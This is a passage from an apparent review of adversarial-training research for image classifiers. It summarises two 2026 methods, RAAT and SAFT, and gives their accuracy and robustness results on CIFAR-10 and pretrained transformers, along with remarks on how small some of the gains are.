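Two methods from 2026 try to improve the trade-off without extra training images. Wang, Ye and colleagues base theirs on an observation about images close to the network's decision boundary. They define these as images that the network classifies correctly but that the adversary can get misclassified with a tenth of its usual budget. Reducing the perturbations of these images during training hardly changed the network's final robustness but could improve standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of all other images made the network much less robust.

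Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two versions of each training image through ordinary changes such as cropping, attacks both and blends the results. An added term in the training loss penalises the network if its output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. This is meant to make the network's output change gradually as an image changes, without crossing into another class.

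On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT has a standard accuracy of 83.7% and a robust accuracy of 47.9% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. These are 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than for plain adversarial training, but only 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than for Cons-AT, an earlier method that also encourages consistent outputs, and those last two differences are within the variation between runs. Under a simpler ten-step attack, RAAT's robust accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, so more than half of this advantage disappears under the stronger AutoAttack.

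Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, an existing training procedure. On a close relative of ResNet-18, the combination reaches 82.8% standard and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for RPAT, the most recent method in their comparison. Both gains are smaller than those from the larger network in the table above.

Wang, Ding and Wang start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and adjust only a small part of it. In their transformer, 5% of the parameters account for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training, so training is mostly directed at changing them. Setting these parameters to zero after training cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. Setting a random 5% to zero cut robust accuracy only to 39.5% and standard accuracy only to 81.8%.

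Their method, SAFT, finds these parameters in one pass through the training data and then trains only them. On the same transformer, its standard accuracy is 3.0 points higher than that of LoRA, a common way to adapt a large network by training small additional matrices, and its accuracy against a 20-step attack is 2.8 points higher. SAFT trains 3.1 million parameters, while LoRA trains 4.7 million.

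SAFT was also more robust than training all the parameters under all four attacks that Wang, Ding and Wang tried, including AutoAttack. On two other transformers, it came close to full training but did not match it. The full set of parameters can represent every function that the restricted set can, so a lack of suitable functions cannot explain why full training did worse on the first transformer. Either full training failed to find those functions, or it fitted the training images in a way that generalized less well to new ones.
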